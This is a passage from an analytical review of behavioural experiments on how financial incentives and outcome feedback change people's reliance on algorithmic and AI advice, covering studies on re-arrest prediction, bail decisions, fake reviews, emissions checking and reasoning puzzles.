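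This pattern makes sense if mentioning experts made the advice more agreeable without making it seem more accurate. In the formula above, lowering π has less effect as *b* grows. If the description had convinced people that the algorithm was more accurate, it should have had a larger effect on those with money at stake.

The details of the experts' role seem to have little effect on credibility. In a follow-up survey, Greiner and colleagues gave 1,516 students different accounts of how the experts and the algorithm had worked together. In one, the experts' view had half the weight, and in another it had a fifth. In others, the experts adjusted the algorithm's estimate or the algorithm adjusted theirs. Average credibility was between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 10 for every version.

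### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is the timing of the advice. Greiner and colleagues' participants had to make their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so accepting the advice saved them little effort, and working hard on the first estimate did not stop them from using the advice later. In the honours-roll task, people had the rule from the start. Once they applied it, they had nothing left to do, so the obvious way to try harder was to override it.

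The kind of answer may matter too. When people estimate a price, they can rely more on an algorithm without giving up their own view by moving part of the way toward its advice, which they can't do with a yes-or-no answer.

The honours-roll rule also looked easy to beat because it only counted A's, and anyone could see what it left out. A model trained on thousands of listings, by contrast, plainly has information that a participant lacks. People also had decades between the two experiments to get used to computers that outperform them, but that explanation is hard to test.

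Overconfidence is a less convincing explanation on its own. Greiner and colleagues found that performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.08 even among participants they classed as overconfident. It rose by 0.15 among the rest, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Overconfidence may weaken the effect of pay, but it did not reverse that effect in this experiment.

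No experiment has yet tested these explanations against each other. One simple test would be to give everyone the honours-roll rule but make half of them answer before applying it.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, the registered trial in which people count objects, may show whether paying for accuracy changes reliance in the direction that improves accuracy. Participants state the most they would pay for the AI's recommendations, and a computer draws a price between 5 cents and $1.05. They buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than their limit, so they gain nothing by understating their limit. Turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 37.5 cents with the smallest penalty and 62.5 cents with the largest. Participants who expect the AI to do better than they would should therefore offer more when the penalty is larger,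 while those who expect to beat it should offer only what the saved effort is worth to them.

### A better algorithm and a graver task

Caring more about the result doesn't always make people choose the more accurate option. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that could provide a service using either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40.

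Each student read about one of six services. Three could have serious consequences if they went wrong: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. The odds and the pay were the same for all six.

Students chose the algorithm less often when the consequences were serious, the opposite of what Filiz and colleagues expected. Of the 71 students with a serious service, 35 (49%) chose the human experts, compared with 21 of the 72 (29%) with a less serious one. Students also rated the seriousness of the situation from 0 to 10, and each additional point was associated with a drop of about four percentage points in the chance of choosing the algorithm (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3).

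A card draw decided whether the service succeeded, so the students could not have thought that the experts would save a patient. Students who chose the algorithm drew from a pack with seven winning cards out of ten, and those who chose the experts drew from a pack with six. About half of those with a serious service gave up an average of 40 cents to choose the human experts. They may have been expressing a view on who ought to read scans or judge criminal cases.

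The services also differed in ways other than seriousness. Weather forecasting already depends heavily on computers, and criminal cases raise moral questions that recipes don't. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Only the division by seriousness, which they had set out to test, produced a statistically significant difference. But with about 24 students per service, the result needs to be replicated.

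Since the bonus was always €4, the experiment doesn't show what higher pay would do. Filiz and colleagues guess that raising it to €8 would make little difference, but the formula implies that it would change some students' choices. At €4, a student should choose the experts if having humans do the work is worth more than 40 cents to her. At €8, it would have to be worth more than 80 cents, so students who value it at between 40 and 80 cents would switch to the algorithm.

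### Losing money on hotel reviews

If people and the AI are about equally accurate, pay can improve results only by helping people tell when each is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested this with 302 online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get about 55% of such reviews right, and Haduong and Smith chose reviews so that the AI was right on half.

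Each participant judged 24 reviews, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice, and got no feedback after two practice reviews. Eight reviews paid 50 cents for a correct final answer. Another eight paid the same but deducted 80 cents for a wrong one. The remaining eight paid 50 cents only if the participant answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw the advice alone, another saw it with highlights on the words that influenced the classifier's prediction, and a third saw it with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

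Haduong and Smith expected the threat of losing money to improve reliance. People facing this threat took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. It rose slightly among people who saw no explanation and fell slightly among those who read one from ChatGPT.

The effect of paying for accuracy on reliance depended on the explanation. Without explanations, relative self-reliance fell by 6%, meaning people gave up more of their correct answers. With ChatGPT's explanations, it fell by 8%, and people also accepted 5% less of the advice that could have corrected them. With highlighted words, people accepted more of the helpful advice and kept their correct answers about as often as before.

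The evidence that payment pressure harmed reliance and accuracy is weaker than Haduong and Smith's conclusion suggests. Using statistical models, they estimated that pressure reduced self-reliance and accuracy, but these estimates appear to combine the effect of the threat of losing money with that of the time limit, which was larger. People rushed, taking about 20 seconds per review although they had 30, and some said they had simply gone along with the AI.

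The task left little room for improvement. Someone who is right 55% of the time would earn an average of 27.5 cents per review under the first scheme but lose 8.5 cents under the second. She would need to be right 62% of the time to break even, and would lose an average of 15 cents per review by copying the AI. Several participants admitted to guessing because they couldn't find any useful clues in the reviews. Paying for accuracy can't help when people have no clues to use, and people who feel unsure and fear a loss may become more willing to abandon a correct answer.

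### A bonus for diagnosing block creatures

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) combined larger payments with a more serious story. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of eight blocks. A creature was ill if it had at least two of the listed symptoms. The final analysis covered 52 people, who judged 40 pictures alone and then the same 40 in a different order with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

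One group read that the disease was mild, and could earn a £1.50 bonus that shrank if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening and saw a warning on the screen. They could earn £4.50, but the bonus shrank below 90% and disappeared at 75%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

People in the high-stakes group spent longer on each picture when they had the AI's help, but were no more accurate. They also made more mistakes on the pictures where the AI was wrong. Both groups gave the AI a median trust rating of 3.38.

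The payment rules make it stranger that the high-stakes group caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Someone who always followed the AI would be right 70% of the time, which would earn £1, or two thirds of the bonus, in the low-stakes group but nothing in the high-stakes group. The larger bonus also gave the high-stakes group a good reason to catch the mistakes. Participants had practised on 20 pictures with the correct answers shown, and the AI was wrong on six of them, so they had a chance to notice that its advice alone would not be enough.

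Neither group was good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In the low-stakes group, the median person accepted 61% of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer and kept 42% of their correct first answers when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, the figures were 67% and 33%. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as it would if people switched at random. The higher stakes may have made people slightly more willing to switch, but neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

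In Johnson's low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice, with about three times the odds for each standard deviation of extra time. In the high-stakes group, people who took longer did about as well as those who answered quickly (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). These estimates do not support Johnson's claim that, under higher stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. People may also have taken longer because the pictures were confusing.

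The larger bonus came with a harder target and a frightening story, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. Someone who thinks the 90% target is out of reach might give up on their own judgment, and someone worried about a dangerous disease might prefer not to contradict the AI.

### A prize for checking emissions figures

In other experiments, following the AI was a poor strategy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Workers saw a table and a suggestion written by the researchers, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect.

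Each worker checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions last, but this made no clear difference to what workers did next. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong. A worker who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%, while the actual average was about 67%.

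Half of the workers read that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75. The offer made no meaningful difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions, rejected right ones or answered correctly. The experiment was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between two other groups, so any effect of the bonus on accuracy was probably small.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5p, on top of a fixed £1.95. A prize for the top tenth also gives people who think they are far from the top little reason to try harder.

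They also suggest that workers were already doing their best. People caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number, about 77% of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. A larger prize might have made people check the numbers more carefully, but they still would not have known the rules unless they had studied them.

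Small changes in effort did affect behaviour. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type marked fewer suggestions as wrong and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Among workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. An employer who wants people to check an AI's work may achieve more by making answers as easy to reject as to accept than by offering a prize.

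### When a wrong answer costs ten cents

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* provides the clearest evidence that paying for accuracy can reduce reliance on bad advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments in 2026 with a total of 3,132 people. Everyone was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the language model giving the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

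The first two experiments did not pay participants for accuracy. Access to the AI reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 36% to 6% in the first and from 44% to 3% in the second. Answering more often was not necessarily a mistake for the participants, since they lost no money for wrong answers.

In the next three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 2, participants also answered a question about how confident they were. Study 3 dropped that question and added a reminder of the payments before every film question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. The percentages in the table are shares of all six questions.

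| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no accuracy pay | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, accuracy pay | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no accuracy pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, accuracy pay | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no accuracy pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, accuracy pay | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

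Paying for accuracy helped people with AI in all three experiments. It helped people without AI almost as much in Study 2, but made no difference to how many questions they got right in Studies 3 and 4. One sentence in the paper's account of Study 4 states this result backwards, but the figures are clear.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payments would make people more willing to say "I don't know", but Studies 2, 3 and 4 gave no support to their further prediction that access to AI would weaken this effect. In Study 3, payments raised the share of "I don't know" answers by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In relative terms, the increase was much larger with AI, where the share went from 2% to 8%.

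People asked for advice less often when they had money at stake. Average requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. If people who didn't ask in Study 3 were right as often as people without AI, the fall in requests would account for about three points of the five-percentage-point gain in accuracy. The rest could come from people who saw the AI's answer and rejected it. In Study 4, everyone saw the advice and the share of right answers still doubled, so people must have overruled some of it.

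They may have done so with help from outside sources, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not record. If paying for accuracy had simply led everyone to use a search engine, people without AI should also have improved in Studies 3 and 4, but they did not. Still, seeing a dubious answer may have given people with AI a reason to check.

Even with money at stake, people with AI did badly. In Study 3, they answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Declining every question would have avoided any loss, but over six questions people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

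The loss is consistent with people responding to the payments, because this scheme makes answering worthwhile for anyone who thinks her answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who believed that the AI was right 70% of the time would expect to gain four cents from each answer she copied, so she had no reason to say "I don't know". In Study 2, average confidence among people paid for accuracy was about 74 out of 100 with AI and about 38 without it. Most of the people with AI were acting sensibly on a mistaken belief, and nothing in the experiment indicated that it was mistaken. The same belief might have led to better results outside the experiment, since several stronger language models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly.

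Similarly, people in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment followed fewer wrong suggestions when the payment was 50 cents than when it was one cent. In both studies, people could catch the AI's mistakes, either by tracing a path or by remembering a film. But because almost none of the AI's advice on the film questions was correct, anything that made people more suspicious of it would have raised their scores. If the AI had been right on half of the questions, the same payments might have made people lose as many right answers as they gained.

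## Experiments that combine feedback and payment

Many jobs provide feedback and payment together. A trader who follows a model's tip can see from her trading account whether the tip was good and how much she earned from it. The feedback helps her decide how much to rely on the model, and the money gives her a reason to make that decision carefully. Each might therefore have a larger effect when the other is present, but experiments that used both have produced very different results.

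### Outcomes first, money second

The re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues had 18 groups, one for every combination of three levels of agreement with the model, three pay schemes, and feedback or no feedback. In the first phase, participants judged 15 defendants, and half of the groups learned the outcome after each final answer. Ten of the 15 were hard cases, and the researchers controlled whether the model agreed with a participant on nine, five or one of them.

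Everyone then judged another 15 defendants, eight of them hard, without feedback. Right answers earned money only in this second phase, either the same amount for both kinds or twice as much for one kind as for the other. Wrong answers earned nothing. The researchers recruited 862 online workers and excluded 369 who failed attention checks, leaving 493.

Feedback made people agree with the model less in the second phase. In the groups whose model had mostly disagreed with them, final answers matched the model's in 66% of cases after feedback and 76% without it, a difference of one or two cases out of 15. The switch fraction fell as well.

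Past agreement with the model had a small effect, and only among people who had received no feedback. In that group, people whose model had agreed with them on five of the ten hard cases later switched about nine percentage points more often than those whose model had agreed on one. The difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was when only difficult cases were counted. The effect was often largest at the middle level of agreement. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have seen a model that nearly always agreed with them as redundant and one that nearly always disagreed as unreliable. Without feedback, more agreement also made people more confident in their own predictions.

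The feedback probably made the model look worse than it was. Participants were right on about 45% of the hard cases in the first phase. On a yes-or-no question, a model that disagrees with a participant is right whenever the participant is wrong, so the model would have got about five of the ten hard cases right whether it mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with participants. Adding three or four of the five easy cases gives about nine out of 15, or 60%, compared with the model's usual 66%. Participants got about eight right, so those who received feedback would have seen a model barely better than they were and had good reason to rely on it less.

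A participant may also have lost little by relying less on the model. Hard cases again made up more than half of the second phase. Since the researchers' two models disagreed on these cases, the one participants saw was probably right on about half of them. Fogliato and colleagues do not report whether feedback changed people's accuracy.

### What the pay schemes should have done

A participant who wants to earn as much as possible should answer "re-arrest" when its probability is above 50% if both answers pay equally, above 33% if "re-arrest" pays more, and above 67% if "no re-arrest" pays more.

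About 40% of the defendants were arrested again. The table shows what three simple strategies would earn per case on average, assuming the model is right 66% of the time both for defendants who were arrested again and for those who were not.

| Pay for correct "re-arrest" / "no re-arrest" | Always answer "re-arrest" | Always answer "no re-arrest" | Always follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.36 / $0.18 | $0.144 | $0.108 | $0.166 |
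| $0.27 / $0.27 | $0.108 | $0.162 | $0.178 |
| $0.18 / $0.36 | $0.072 | $0.216 | $0.190 |

When "no re-arrest" pays more, a participant who answers "no" every time would earn $3.24 over 15 cases, compared with $2.85 for following the model. With so many hard cases, the model was probably right less than 66% of the time, which would widen the gap.

Before they saw the model's advice, participants answered "re-arrest" at nearly the same rate under all three payment schemes, in 57% to 59% of cases. Even a modest response to the money would have produced a much bigger difference. If each participant put the chance of re-arrest between 33% and 67% for just four of her 15 defendants, she should have answered "re-arrest" for all four under one unequal scheme and for none of them under the other. The two groups would then have differed by 27 percentage points.

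Ignoring the pay scheme was costly for people who were paid more for "no re-arrest". If they were as accurate on hard and easy cases as in the first phase, they would have made about $2.38 from their first answers, 86 cents less than they would have made by always answering "no".

The pay schemes did not affect reliance on the model either. Fogliato and colleagues had expected people to rely on it more when the two answers paid different amounts, but unequal pay could have the opposite effect on a participant who did the arithmetic. Suppose the model estimates a 58% chance that a defendant will be re-arrested and so answers "yes". A participant who believes this estimate, and is paid more for a correct "no" than for a correct "yes", expects 10.4 cents from answering "yes" and 15.1 cents from answering "no", so she should answer "no". The agreement fraction and switch fraction would both count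 her answer as not relying on the model, even though she used its estimate.

The experiment also doesn't show whether paying for accuracy affects reliance, because it had no group on a flat fee. Every group earned money for right answers in the second phase, and the amounts were similar. Someone who got all 15 cases right would have made between $3.78 and $4.32, depending on the scheme. The experiment tested whether people respond when one answer pays more than the other.

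### Why the unequal pay had no effect

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have been too small. They had found no effect of pay in a pilot study on loan repayment, and had raised the rewards for this experiment. But 86 cents is about a fifth of the $4.40 that participants earned on average, or about five minutes' wages. Online workers seem unlikely to give that up knowingly.

Sample size explains some of the null results better than others. The 18 groups had only about 27 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a pay effect that appeared only after feedback, or only at one level of agreement. The overall comparison of pay schemes is much more precise because it uses about 164 people per scheme. If individuals' shares of "re-arrest" answers had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between two schemes would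 be about four points.

Inattention can't explain much of the result among the participants who passed the attention checks. After the second phase, 90% of them correctly reported what each kind of right answer paid, and leaving out the other 10% did not change the result. Participants also spent longer on hard cases than on easy ones (45 seconds compared with 40) and felt less sure about the hard ones. However, the attention checks came during the first phase, when only some participants were receiving feedback. If feedback affected who passed, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the feedback. The researchers do not report how many participants in each group failed the checks.

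Most likely, people understood that a correct "no" paid twice as much but did not realise that they should therefore answer "no" about some defendants who would probably be arrested again. That answer may even seem wrong to someone who thinks her job is to say what will happen. Among participants with unequal pay rates, 60% said that the rates had affected their predictions slightly or not at all.

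Fogliato and colleagues could examine this further in their existing data by checking at what probability each group switched from "no" to "yes", since participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. If the switch came at about 50% under every scheme, people were reporting what they thought was more likely. A new experiment could also tell some participants the right threshold. If they then followed it, the difficulty was in calculating the threshold.

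### Feedback and pay in bail decisions

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tested feedback and pay separately on a very similar task. Participants, most of whom had served on a jury, read about 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They answered once before and once after seeing a program's prediction, and knew from the instructions that the program was right 68% of the time.

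In the basic version, 103 people received a fixed fee and no feedback. They changed only 7.6% of their answers after seeing the program's prediction. When their first answer differed from the prediction, they switched to the program's answer 23% of the time.

Twenty other people learned the true outcome after every case, and this made no measurable difference to how often they changed their answers. They already knew how accurate the program was, so they had less to learn from the outcomes than people in the re-arrest experiment, where the researchers said only that the model was well calibrated. Since people in the basic version rarely changed their answers, feedback could not have lowered reliance by much.

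Another 20 people earned £0.20 for each right answer and lost £0.20 for each wrong one. They changed their answers about as often as people on the fixed fee. The margin of error is nearly four percentage points, though, so the true difference between the groups could be half as large as the 7.6%.

Unequal penalties affected people's first answers in this experiment. One group lost £0.50 for wrongly predicting a new crime and £0.10 for wrongly predicting none, so the threshold for answering "yes" was 70%. Another group faced the reverse penalties, with a threshold of 30%. Compared with the fixed fee, the first group predicted new crimes 6.8 percentage points less often and the second 10.9 points more often. Neither scheme changed how often people revised their answers after seeing the program's advice.

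These thresholds are close to the 67% and 33% in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, where people did not respond at all. Perhaps a £0.50 fine draws attention to the mistake to avoid, while a larger reward for one answer leaves people to work out the implications. Researchers could test this by turning the re-arrest rewards into fines. Fines of 36 cents for missing a re-arrest and 18 cents for wrongly predicting one would keep the threshold at 33%. The fines in the bail experiment were larger than the re-arrest rewards, so the amount of money could matter too.

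Two more groups earned money for agreeing with the program, and their results suggest that people do not calculate very carefully. Both received £0.10 whenever their answer matched its prediction. In one group, contradicting the program earned £0.50 if the participant was right and cost £0.20 if she was wrong. If she has a chance *x* of being right, she should contradict it when

0.50*x* − 0.20(1 − *x*) > 0.10

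which means whenever *x* is above 43%. In the other group, contradicting the program earned only £0.20 and cost £0.50, so she should do it only if *x* is above 86%. The second scheme gives people a far stronger reason to follow the program. But people changed their answers about as often under both, 6.2 and 7.9 percentage points more than on the fixed fee, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. They seem to have responded to the idea that agreement pays without working out how much it paid.

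*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) later combined feedback and payment in a larger study of bail decisions, with 878 people who had jury experience. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the paper, giving people feedback and paying them for accuracy had a small effect that was only weakly significant. The effect became clearer when the researchers added strong graphic warnings about the machine's limits. With all three, people followed the advice less, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth, which is discouraging for a task in which outcomes are hard to predict.

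### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

Feedback and payment together had a much larger effect in an experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). The experiment used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

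Participants could consult a chatbot shown beside each question. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but the model's ability hardly mattered because hidden instructions determined its answers. The chatbot gave the right answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It included a short explanation in both cases.

Study 1 provides a baseline without feedback or pay for accuracy. In a university laboratory, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Access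 also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The experiment shows that people accepted wrong answers, but it can't show how much thought they gave them. Someone who checks the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing will give the same answer as someone who copies it without reading. The two are especially hard to tell apart on these questions because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answers on their own.

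Study 3 recruited 450 people online. Some earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonuses nor the feedback. Everyone answered one randomly chosen question without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's wrong answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
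| Chatbot's right answers accepted, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with pay and feedback rejected more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Few interventions have reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. People who rejected a wrong answer also usually gave the right one. Across the three studies combined, when people with pay and feedback consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time, copied the chatbot 58% of the time and made a different mistake about 5% of the time.

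Still, people depended on the chatbot almost as much with pay and feedback as without them. Their accuracy was 36 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, compared with 38 points higher without pay and feedback.

The largest improvement, about 22 points, came on the question that people answered without the chatbot (last row of the table). Pay and feedback seem to have made people better at the questions themselves, and someone who can solve a question will also recognise a wrong answer to it. This could explain the higher rate of rejection even if people did not become more wary of AI.

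The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy more in the group with pay and feedback, by about 19 points compared with working alone (from 64.2% to 45.5%), than in the other group, where the drop was 12 points. Its right answers also helped less, raising accuracy by 17 points instead of 26. Averaged over all the questions on which the chatbot was available, access to it raised accuracy by about seven points for people without pay and feedback but did not help people with them (63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it). These comparisons rest on a single unaided question per person, so the margins of error are wide. But they are consistent with the idea that people who can solve more questions themselves have less to gain from an unreliable assistant and more to lose.

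### Which of the two made the difference?

Shaw and Nave gave people either both pay and feedback or neither, so the design can't separate their effects. Pay or feedback alone could plausibly have produced the whole improvement.

Money could have led people to work longer on each question or to check the chatbot's reasoning. It also gave online participants a reason to look up the answers, although the researchers had asked them not to use other aids.

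Feedback may have worked by showing people that these were trick questions. Someone who answers "10 cents" and immediately learns that she is wrong has reason to distrust the next answer that comes to mind. Since the chatbot's wrong answers were always the tempting ones, this distrust would help her reject them even if she learned nothing about the chatbot.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, accuracy pay without feedback helped people with AI in all three experiments but did not help people without AI in Studies 3 and 4. Feedback might explain why people without AI improved so much in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the difference in tasks might also explain it. Shaw and Nave used puzzles, which a person can solve by thinking harder, while the other paper's questions were about small details in films, which people either remember or don't.

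An experiment with four groups could separate the effects of feedback and accuracy pay. One group would get neither, one only feedback, one only accuracy pay, and one both. Shaw and Nave ran the first and last of these groups. The table shows four hypothetical patterns, all consistent with the rejection rates they found.

| Share of wrong answers rejected | Neither | Feedback only | Pay only | Both |
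|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feedback matters | 20% | 42% | 20% | 42% |
| Only pay matters | 20% | 20% | 42% | 42% |
| Each contributes half | 20% | 31% | 31% | 42% |
| They work only in combination | 20% | 20% | 20% | 42% |

An employer would want to know which row is right before paying bonuses for accuracy. If only feedback matters, the bonuses are wasted. If feedback and payment work only together, the bonuses are wasted unless the company also tells its staff which decisions were right.

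To find out whether pay and feedback strengthen each other, researchers would calculate

(both − pay only) − (feedback only − neither)

This is 22 points in the last row and zero in the others. Measuring it as precisely as a comparison between two halves of a sample takes four times as many people, here 1,800 instead of 450, because it combines the random error of four small groups.

Answers to the first question in Shaw and Nave's existing data could provide a clue. Participants received feedback only after answering, so at that point the group with pay and feedback had a payment incentive but had not yet learned anything from outcomes. If this group already did better on that question, feedback can't have taught them how. But expecting to be marked right or wrong might have motivated them, and one question per person would give only a rough estimate.

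A new experiment should also end with some questions that offer neither pay nor feedback, much as Fogliato and colleagues measured the effect of feedback after it had stopped. People who had learned something about the questions or the chatbot would probably keep their advantage, while people who had only tried harder for the money might lose it.

Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should weaken people's deference to the chatbot if they defer because they think it is accurate. But feedback on a few questions can't change a strong belief much. Suppose someone expects the chatbot to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get nine out of ten questions right. If she then consults it on four questions and learns that it got two right, her estimate falls to 11 out of 14, or 79%. That is still above the 64% that people who received pay and feedback scored on their own, so she would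 have good reason to keep accepting its answers whenever she could not work out the question herself.

### When payment gets in the way of learning

Payment might also change what people learn from feedback. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) studied this in five experiments without AI. It points out that people use feedback to learn both how a task works and how well they are doing. The two can be hard to separate. A student who gets a low grade, for example, can't be sure whether she wrote a bad essay or has a strict teacher.

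In each round, participants saw a number and chose another number between 1 and 1,000. The best choice depended on the number they saw, through a rule that they had to discover. After each choice they received a score but did not learn what the best choice would have been. The score was

500 − *a* × (distance from the best choice)²

The researchers varied *a*, the strictness of the scoring. A choice that was 50 away from the best one scored 475 points under the lenient version, 375 under the intermediate one and −750 under the strict one. Participants did not know the scoring formula.

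The first experiment had 121 participants, who each made 60 choices in two rounds. Half received a fixed payment. The others earned one cent for each point their average score in a round was above zero, up to $5. The table shows how far, on average, their choices were from the best ones, so smaller numbers are better.

| Scoring | Paid for score | Not paid for score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 141 | 211 |
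| Intermediate | 149 | 144 |
| Strict | 199 | 181 |

Payment clearly helped under lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, people did slightly worse with payment than without it. The decline could be due to chance, but the effect of payment differed significantly between the two scoring schemes.

Hogarth and colleagues explain this by how people react to their scores. People keep and refine a strategy after a good score and try something else after a bad one, and money makes them refine more carefully and search harder. Under strict scoring, even a fairly good strategy produces very bad scores, so people who care most about the money may be the quickest to abandon it. The choices partly fit this account. In the second round, payment made people much more consistent under lenient scoring but not under strict scoring.

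They express the idea in a simple model. If *x* is the strictness of the scoring, performance is proportional to

*ux*^λ − *vx*

where λ is between 0 and 1. The first term is the benefit of more informative scores, which grows ever more slowly as scoring gets stricter. The second is the harm from abandoning good strategies. Payment increases both *u* and *v*, so it helps when scoring is lenient and can hurt when it is strict. For example, if λ is one half and payment raises *u* by 1 and *v* by 2, payment improves performance only when √*x* is below one half, or *x* is below 0.25.

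Hogarth and colleagues found no sign of another possible explanation, that people under strict scoring gave up. Although only 5% of that group finished the second round with an average above zero, which they needed to earn anything, the group spent about as long on the task as the others, and their performance did not decline towards the end of a round.

The effect of payment also depended on the payment rule. In the third experiment, even poor scores earned some money, and payment no longer affected performance under either lenient or strict scoring, although paid participants spent longer on the task. Payment seems to change learning most when pay differs sharply between success and failure.

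In the fifth experiment, participants also saw the best choice after each decision. Their choices in the second round were about 29 away from the best ones on average, compared with about 139 in the first experiment. Strict scoring no longer made choices worse, and payment made no measurable difference. The researchers excluded 11 people with extreme results, ten of whom had strict scoring.

The fourth experiment tested whether people learn better if they don't worry about their score. For two rounds, one group's only instruction was to find out how the task worked. In the third round, when all participants earned money for their scores, this group did better than people who had spent the first two rounds trying to score well without pay, and about as well as people who had earned money from the start. This group also understood the task better than the others, but took about 54% longer.

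Fogliato and colleagues' experiment used a similar order. It showed participants outcomes in the first phase and offered them money in the second, so the payment could not interfere with what they learned from the outcomes or encourage them to study the outcomes more closely.

Hogarth and colleagues' account could help explain why pay and feedback together worked so well in Shaw and Nave's experiment and so poorly in bail decisions. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback always rewarded good reasoning, because anyone who solved a puzzle correctly was told she was right. Nobody lost money for a mistake. A person who follows a 68% accurate program is told she was wrong about a third of the time, even if following it is the best strategy. If each error also costs her money, she may be quicker to try something worse, as people did when pay for accuracy made them abandon the honours-roll rule.

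This explanation remains untested for AI advice. Researchers could test it by giving everyone feedback on re-arrest cases, paying only half of them for accuracy, and counting how often people in each group stop following the model right after it makes a mistake.

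## Whether small payments can stand in for real stakes

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who could earn a few cents, or at most a few dollars, for being right. A judge reading a risk score or a doctor reading an AI's diagnosis has different reasons to be careful. If those reasons change how people treat AI advice, the experimental results may not apply in courts and hospitals.

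### What the money replaces

Participants' answers in a re-arrest experiment don't affect whether anyone goes to jail, so accuracy pay gives them a reason to care about being right. It also makes their behaviour easier to interpret. Someone on a flat fee may follow bad advice just to finish, but someone who loses money by following it has probably misjudged it.

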